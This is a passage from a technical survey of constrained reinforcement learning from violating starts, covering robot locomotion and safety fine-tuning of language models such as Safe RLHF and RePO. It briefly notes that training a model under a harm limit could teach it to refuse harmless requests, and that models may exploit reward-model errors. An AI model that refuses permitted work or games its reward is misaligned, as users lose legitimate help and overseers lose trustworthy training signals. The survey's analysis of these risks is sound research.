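CRPO comes closest to a cost-only warm-up because it takes separate cost steps, yet it still reached a reward of 22.28 with its strictest cost threshold. An algorithm can therefore ignore reward for a time without leaving the robot idle, provided it returns to reward once the cost is acceptable. But this implementation rechecked the cost after every small update within a batch, so its cost-only periods may have been very short.

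When satisfying a constraint requires performing the task, reducing violations can teach the task itself. For example, a robot that stands still violates a constraint to follow its speed command. In one version of *CaT*, constraints defined the whole locomotion task, and the robot learned agile movement. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) also takes up the idea of training robots without a reward function. However, CPO's recovery step differs from *CaT*'s training method and might not teach the skill as well.

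### Limits that follow the policy

In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) start with a loose limit and tighten it as the policy improves. Their method builds on IPO, whose logarithmic barrier is undefined when the cost exceeds the limit. They trained walking robots under 11 constraints on such things as joint angles, torque, body contact with the ground, and gait. They argue that correcting one violated constraint at a time becomes inefficient with so many. (This is not the team that developed SDAC.)

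At update i, they replace each limit d with

d_i = max(d, J_C(π_i) + αd),

where α is 0.02 in their main experiments. If the Point robot has a cost of 60 and a limit of 25, its working limit is 60.5. When the cost falls to 50, the working limit becomes 50.5, and once the cost is at or below 24.5, the original limit applies. The current policy is always under the working limit by at least αd, so the barrier always has a value. (The printed formula needs a positive d. For foot clearance, where d is negative, it would put the working limit below the current cost, so the code presumably handles this case differently.)

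The barrier has the same effect on the policy gradient as a multiplier of 1/(t × margin), where t sets how steep the barrier is and the margin is the gap between the cost and the working limit. The margin is αd throughout a violation, so the multiplier stays at 1/(tαd) however large the excess is. Above the limit, the method therefore behaves much like a Lagrangian method with a fixed multiplier, and the update still includes the reward. With t = 100 and a weight of 1 on the reward advantage, the standardised cost advantage has a weight of 20 for a constraint with a limit of 0.025 per time step, and 2 for the gait constraint, whose limit is 0.25.

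The working limit follows no fixed schedule and falls only when the policy's cost falls. If the penalty weight is too low, the cost can therefore settle above d, with the working limit just above the cost. Sensitivity tests by Kim and colleagues fit this account. Raising either α or t tenfold cuts the penalty weight during a violation tenfold. In those two tests, a measure of unwanted body motion ended at 0.44 and 0.45, above its limit of 0.35, compared with 0.32 under the main settings. Reducing t tenfold kept costs well below their limits but lowered the reward for following commands. A very small α allowed only small policy updates early on, which could slow training.

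Kim and colleagues trained seven simulated robots, six with four legs and one with two, weighing from 11 to 135 kilograms. After 1.6 billion time steps, every robot met all its limits with the same α and t. P3O finished much closer to the limits. Its joint-position cost was 0.025, exactly at the limit, compared with 0.015 for Kim and colleagues' method. They also ran the policies on two physical robots. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from one of them, Raibo, the costs for joint angle, speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all below the limit of 0.025.

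These results are good evidence that training can begin in violation of several constraints and end with a feasible policy. They do not show that a moving limit works better than recovery steps, because Kim and colleagues compared their method with CPO only on computation time. Kim and colleagues also do not report how much cost the robots incurred before first meeting the limits.

A loose limit does not make the early policies any safer. A robot with a cost of 60 meets a working limit of 60.5, but it spends the same time in hazards whatever the limit. CPO could keep its policies close to the working limit while the robot's cost remained far above the real one.

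A related approach keeps the limit fixed and gradually raises the penalty weight on cost. Lee and colleagues noticed that training settled too early on a poor policy when they enforced the constraints, so they started the weight at 0.1 and raised it to 0.2, which their formula reaches after about 1,730 iterations.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) applies a moving threshold to planning. The agent uses a learned model of its environment to simulate sequences of actions. It prefers plans with predicted cost no higher than the average for plans from its current policy, and predicted reward no lower than that average. If the current policy violates the constraint, this rule would accept a plan with equally high predicted cost, so the agent relies on separate policy training, with a strict cost threshold of 0.1, to become safe.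 Latyshev and colleagues tested the method on Safety Gymnasium, not on physical legged robots.

More recent locomotion studies extend constrained learning to other robots and limits. *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), the published version of the study by Lee and colleagues, uses three robot models. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) is about a two-legged robot called Bolt, and *ECO* (2026) limits energy use in humanoid walking.

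### Whether the full limit is too strict at first

According to *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a constraint that stays fixed throughout training is "too stringent, especially at an early stage" and makes learning overly conservative.

In the paper's alternative, the policy improves its reward in states from which it can already stay safe and works on safety in the others. A robot that can balance on flat ground but not on stairs would practise its task on flat ground and practise balancing on stairs. The method's theory covers rules that must hold at every step in a deterministic system, so it does not apply directly to limits on expected cost.

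The locomotion results in *CaT* support the objection to strict early enforcement. When any violation ended the episode, the robot failed to learn to walk. A version that treated every constraint as hard also failed. *CaT* suggests that the first failure occurred because an untrained robot always breaks some constraint, so it gets no useful feedback on either reward or constraints. Both schemes are harsher than CPO, though, because a CPO agent still learns from the cost while taking recovery steps.

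The usual reply to the objection is that violations on real hardware cause damage. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, give the example of a four-legged robot that falls while learning to run and is too badly damaged to try again. Chow and colleagues accept that free exploration may be fine in a simulator, but not where it could cause damage. Learning slowly and cautiously on hardware may therefore cost less than repairing it.

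This reply supports caution in general more than it supports CPO. When training starts in violation, both CPO and a Lagrangian method run unsafe policies at first. The better choice for hardware is the method that does less damage before it meets the constraint, and an algorithm that ignores reward during recovery does not always do less damage.

### Training in simulation and on physical robots

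In a simulator, early violations waste only computing time. Kim and colleagues write that safe exploration "is not important when the robot is trained in the simulation". Lee and colleagues describe training directly on hardware as "both impractical and hazardous". Kim and colleagues' controllers act 100 times per second, so a single physical robot would need about 185 days of continuous operation to complete 1.6 billion time steps.

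Methods that keep reward in the update, such as Lagrangian methods, penalties and moving limits, are therefore better suited to simulation. The locomotion studies show that such methods can produce walking policies with few violations and little loss of reward. Their main risk in a simulator is that a badly chosen penalty weight can waste a training run, since there is no physical robot to damage.

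Training in simulation is also the most practical way to obtain a feasible policy before working on hardware, but that policy may not be feasible on the robot. Lee and colleagues tested an N-P3O policy on a physical robot with legs and wheels. The robot's joint speed briefly exceeded the limit twice as it crossed a 20-centimetre block, although the policy violated the limits less than a PPO policy trained with penalties. The team had left room for such errors by setting the training limits below the hardware limits, at 6 radians per second instead of about 8 and 75 newton metres of torque instead of about 100.

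If training continues on the robot, updates that aim to stay within the limit look more suitable than a Lagrangian method whose multiplier restarts at zero, because that method would at first optimise for reward alone. Keeping the multiplier from the end of simulated training could reduce this problem. CPO may not do less harm, however, given its high cost rate in Safety Gym. The locomotion studies do not show which approach is better on a robot, because Kim and colleagues and Lee and colleagues did all their training in simulation.

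Whichever method runs on the robot, its limit applies only to an average, even after the policy has recovered from its early violations. Kim and colleagues allow unwanted body contact in 2.5% of time steps, which at 100 steps per second is 9,000 steps in an hour. A damaging fall could use only a few of those steps, so the robot could fall and still stay within the limit.

Preventing individual accidents requires a separate safeguard that checks or overrides actions. Some methods use a second, safe policy that takes over when the robot is in danger. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a safety critic, a network designed to overestimate the probability that an action will lead to failure. The agent samples actions from its policy until one has an estimated risk below a threshold. If none of 100 samples does, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. In five simulated settings, this reduced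 the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier safe exploration methods.

Their threshold is (1 − γ)(χ − f), where χ is the permitted probability of failure in an episode and f is the failure rate in the previous round of training. When f is above χ, the threshold is negative. Because a probability cannot be negative, normally no action passes, and the agent takes the least risky action it has sampled. After a violating start, the filter works much like a recovery step applied to single actions.

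The critic also has to learn what failure looks like. Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that the agent must fail a few times for this to happen, unless the critic can learn from existing data. Without such data, protection against the robot's first falls has to come from equipment that needs no training, such as a harness or a torque cut-off in the motor controller.

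## Fine-tuning a language model that starts above a harm limit

Early violations do little direct harm when developers fine-tune a language model, much as when they train a robot in a simulator. The model answers a set of prompts, other models score the answers, and no user has to see them.

Training also often starts in violation, because a model that has learned to follow instructions may follow harmful ones too. In *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two such models under a cost limit of 0. Alpaca-7B started with an average cost of 6.24, and only 44% of its answers were within the limit. Llama3.2-3B, after training on the same kind of instructions, started with an average cost of 7.51.

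### How Safe RLHF works

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) adapted PPO-Lagrangian to this setting. The policy is the language model, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. The reward and the cost come at the end of the answer.

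The method first separates helpfulness from harm. Crowdworkers label each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation and self-harm. They then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model C learns from the harmlessness rankings to give more harmful answers higher scores, and from the safety labels to score unsafe answers above zero and safe ones below zero. These costs can therefore be negative, unlike the hazard costs in Safety Gym.

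The constraint is that the average of C over prompts and answers must be at or below a limit d. Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds, with limits of 0, −3 and −3. PPO weights reward and cost by 1/(1 + λ) and λ/(1 + λ), as in OmniSafe. The multiplier follows the rule

ln λ ← ln λ + αλc,

where α is its learning rate and c is the excess cost, estimated with a moving average.

This rule keeps λ positive but makes its initial value matter more than under the ordinary update, because λ changes more slowly when it is small. If the excess stays at 6.24 and α is 0.01, as in the first round, λ rises from 1 to above 2 in 9 updates, compared with 17 under the ordinary update. Starting from 0.1, λ needs about 145 updates to reach 1, compared with 15 under the ordinary update.

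The three rounds started with multipliers of 1, 0.5 and 1. A value of 1 weights reward and cost equally from the first policy update, which suits a policy that starts in violation of the constraint better than the initial value of zero in the 2017 CPO comparison.

Over the three rounds, the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human raters also found the final model more helpful than Alpaca-7B. These results show that a Lagrangian method can be part of a successful recovery, but they don't isolate its effect, because from the second round researchers also attacked the current model, added prompts that exposed new weaknesses, and trained new reward and cost models.

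Dai and colleagues tested the adaptive multiplier more directly by comparing it with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights improved one objective at the expense of the other, and GPT-4 judged the improvements from even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, to be smaller than those from the adaptive multiplier.

The constraint applies to the cost model's scores, not to harm itself. The cost model correctly classified about 96% of test answers as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only about 85% in the next two.

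### Why developers use a multiplier instead of CPO's update

A Lagrangian method adds only one number, λ, to the quantities that PPO needs for a reward and a cost. CPO also has to compute the vectors H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b, each of which takes 28 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion parameters at four bytes per number. Computing them with the conjugate gradient method requires several more vectors of the same size and repeated passes through the model, and the line search then tests candidate models.

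Safe RLHF already needs a lot of memory because it keeps the language model, a frozen copy of its starting version, the reward model, the cost model, and networks that estimate future reward and cost. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the memory and computation that Safe RLHF requires.

A harm limit is also a passive constraint, because a model can meet it by refusing every request. A long series of recovery steps could therefore teach the model to refuse harmless requests.

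### The pull of the starting model

RLHF usually subtracts from the reward a penalty of β times the KL divergence between the current model and the starting model π₀. The penalty discourages the model from exploiting errors in the reward model. It is fixed to π₀ for the whole round, so it also affects where training ends, whereas CPO's trust region moves with the current policy and limits only how fast the policy changes. If π₀ violates the harm limit, the KL penalty pulls the model back towards a violating policy.

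Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, give a formula for the best policy at a fixed multiplier. In the notation used here, it is

π_λ(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp((R(x, y) − λC(x, y)) / β),

where x is the prompt and y the answer.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The harmful one has a reward of 2 and a cost of 5, and a refusal has a reward of 0 and a cost of −5. To meet a limit of 0, the model may give the harmful answer at most half the time. If π₀ gives it 80% of the time, the starting odds are 4 to 1, and the multiplier has to satisfy

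4 exp((2 − 10λ) / β) = 1, so λ = (2 + β ln 4) / 10.

Without the penalty pulling the policy towards π₀, the required multiplier would be 0.2. It rises to 0.214 with β = 0.1, 0.339 with β = 1, and 0.893 with β = 5. If π₀ instead gave the harmful answer only 20% of the time, the penalty would pull the policy towards safety, and a multiplier of 0.061 would be enough with β = 1.

A result by Huang and colleagues implies that raising λ by a small amount Δ lowers the expected cost by about ΔV/β, where V is the average variance of cost among answers to the same prompt. If the expected cost exceeds the limit by a small amount c, λ must therefore rise by about βc/V to remove the excess. This increase is larger when the KL penalty, β, is stronger or when the model's answers to a given prompt are about equally harmful.

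Safe RLHF strengthens this pull as the multiplier rises, because it attaches half of the KL penalty to the reward and half to the cost. When the reward has weight 1, the total KL penalty has weight (1 + λ)β/2. As λ goes to infinity, the policy approaches one proportional to π₀ exp(−2C/β), which does not minimise cost. In the two-answer example, no multiplier could bring the policy within the limit if β were above about 14.4. Dai and colleagues used β = 0.1, for which the example needs a multiplier of only 0.208, so the effect was probably modest in their runs.

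At the start of each round, they also replaced π₀ with the previous round's model. Once a round has produced a safer model, the KL penalty pulls the next round's model towards it instead of towards Alpaca-7B.

### Average limits and limits on each answer

The main objection to Safe RLHF is that very safe answers can offset harmful ones. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". In their example, two answers with costs of −10 and 5 have an average cost of −2.5, which meets a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe.

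Dai and colleagues first stated the goal as a limit on the cost of every answer, but they replaced it with a limit on the average because the stricter version is difficult for reinforcement learning. An average lets low-cost answers offset high-cost ones, and lowering the limit reduces this but doesn't prevent it. For example, costs of −14 and 5 average −4.5, which meets even the limit of −3.

Peng and colleagues studied the problem on prompts for which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half its answers were unsafe. Further training with Safe RLHF did not make the model safer. Near the end of their runs, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe.

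Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO) penalises max(C, 0) for each answer, where C is the answer's cost, so one answer's negative cost cannot cancel another's positive cost. It optimises reward alone on safe answers and a mix of reward and cost on unsafe ones. The penalty weight rises with the average of max(C, 0), up to a limit, and never falls.

The table shows their results from the two violating starts. The helpfulness column gives the change in the average reward score.

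| Starting model | Training | Average cost | Answers within the limit | Safe according to GPT-4 | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% | – |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | none | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% | −1.20 |
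| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% | +0.16 |

Both methods recovered from both starts. The Safe RLHF result for Llama3.2-3B also illustrates the objection, because the average cost was almost 7 below the limit while 23% of the answers exceeded it. That low average may not be typical of a Lagrangian method, because the multiplier in that run could not fall below 1, so training kept penalising cost after the model had met the limit.

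RePO and Safe RLHF differed in more than the per-answer penalty, although Peng and colleagues treat the comparison as a test of that penalty alone. On Llama3.2-3B, RePO's learning rate for the language model was 2.5 times Safe RLHF's, and RePO scaled the reward objective down to a twentieth. On Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with a model the Safe RLHF team had already released. Some of RePO's advantage may therefore come from tuning.

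A strict limit on every answer is also impossible to meet exactly, because a language model normally gives some probability to every sequence of tokens, including harmful ones. In a long training run, RePO's penalty weight would therefore keep rising until it reached its upper limit, which was 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B, and RePO would then be a fixed-penalty method.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that enforcing safety on each sample leads to brittle optimisation of the worst violation. This criticism applies only partly to RePO, which averages the positive costs rather than optimising the single worst one. The paper's own method uses a fixed penalty on the amount by which the average cost exceeds the limit. This avoids adjusting a multiplier, but safe answers can still offset harmful ones. For the answers with costs of −10 and 5, its penalty is zero, while RePO's is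 2.5 times the penalty weight.

### Computing the multiplier before training

Huang and colleagues avoid the early period in which the multiplier is too low by estimating, from π₀'s answers alone, how much each multiplier would reduce harm. This works because, with a KL penalty, the best policy for any multiplier is a reweighted version of π₀.

Their method first samples answers from the starting model and scores them for helpfulness and safety. It then finds the multiplier that minimises

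β E_x ln E_y exp((R(x, y) − λ(C(x, y) − d)) / β),

where the answers y come from π₀. With one constraint, this is a convex problem in one unknown, and solving it requires no further training of the language model. The method then trains the model once, with R − λC as a fixed reward.

Huang and colleagues drew 128 answers from Alpaca-7B for each of 1,000 prompts. They computed multipliers for eight required safety improvements, from −1.4 to 5.4 on the cost model's scale, and fine-tuned a model with each multiplier. The measured improvements were close to the predictions and nearly met the requirements. Even the largest required improvement may have been too small to bring the model's cost down to 0, since Alpaca-7B started at 6.24 on the prompts that Peng and colleagues used.

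The method is likely to work less well when the starting model almost never gives a safe answer. If only one answer in a thousand is a refusal, 128 samples will contain no refusals about 88% of the time, and the calculation will then include no examples of the behaviour that training is meant to encourage. A fixed multiplier also cannot adjust if training removes less cost than predicted. Finally, although the method removes the delay in setting the multiplier, the language model still begins in violation and becomes safer only as training changes it.

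### Work from 2025 and 2026

Most recent methods for this problem still use a multiplier. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* keeps the limit on expected cost but learns from preference data more directly. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that handle images as well as text.

Other methods aim to stabilise the multiplier. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) proposes optimistic updates that reduce oscillation, and proves that the last model converges. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) re-optimises the multiplier before each policy update. This should shorten the delay after a violating start, but the language-model test used a model with only 70 million parameters, a hundredth the size of Alpaca-7B.

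*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) links projection to Lagrangian methods. Projecting a distribution over answers onto an expected-cost limit multiplies each answer's probability by exp(−λC), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier and C is the answer's cost, and then rescales the result. The paper's algorithm, SAFETY-GRPO, therefore alternates policy updates with multiplier updates. The reward in the policy update is −λC, so the update optimises only for safety, much like a recovery step.

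*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) presents the closest recent method to a CPO-style update. The method applies to supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The constraint limits the share of safety examples on which the model becomes noticeably worse than it was at the start. If the ordinary gradient step would break the constraint, the method makes the smallest correction that satisfies the constraint to first order. Like CPO, it computes the weight on safety from scratch at every step.

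Entesari and Fazlyab tested their method with training data in which half the examples were harmful. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Qwen-3.5-4B model to classify the sentiment of text. Before fine-tuning, the model gave harmful answers to 35.0% of test prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 54.6%, while their method kept it at 34.0%. Task accuracy was 95.7% with their method and 97.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

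The method's limit is relative to the starting model, so training starts within the limit however harmful that model is. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 78.6% of the test prompts before this fine-tuning and 77.6% after it on the same task. The method preserved the model's existing level of safety, as intended, but under an absolute limit of, say, 10%, the model would have started far above the limit. From such a start, the paper's settings would make each update try to remove the whole predicted excess at once, as the Euclidean version of projection does. The paper's experiments did not include this case.

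No published study appears to have compared a CPO-style update with a Lagrangian method from the same violating language model. The main comparisons by Entesari and Fazlyab include neither CPO nor a Lagrangian baseline. Peng and colleagues started different methods from the same violating models, but none used a trust-region or projection update for the constraint. They dismiss projection as possibly infeasible because it would have to search an enormous space of answers. That objection is reasonable when the limit applies to every answer, but projection onto an average limit can work with the model's parameters and an estimated cost gradient.

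Computation is also less of an obstacle with low-rank adapters, which are small sets of added parameters, than with full fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab train only these adapters, and their correction roughly doubles the time per step. CPO's vectors would also be much smaller, but CPO would still need the conjugate gradient calculation and the line search.
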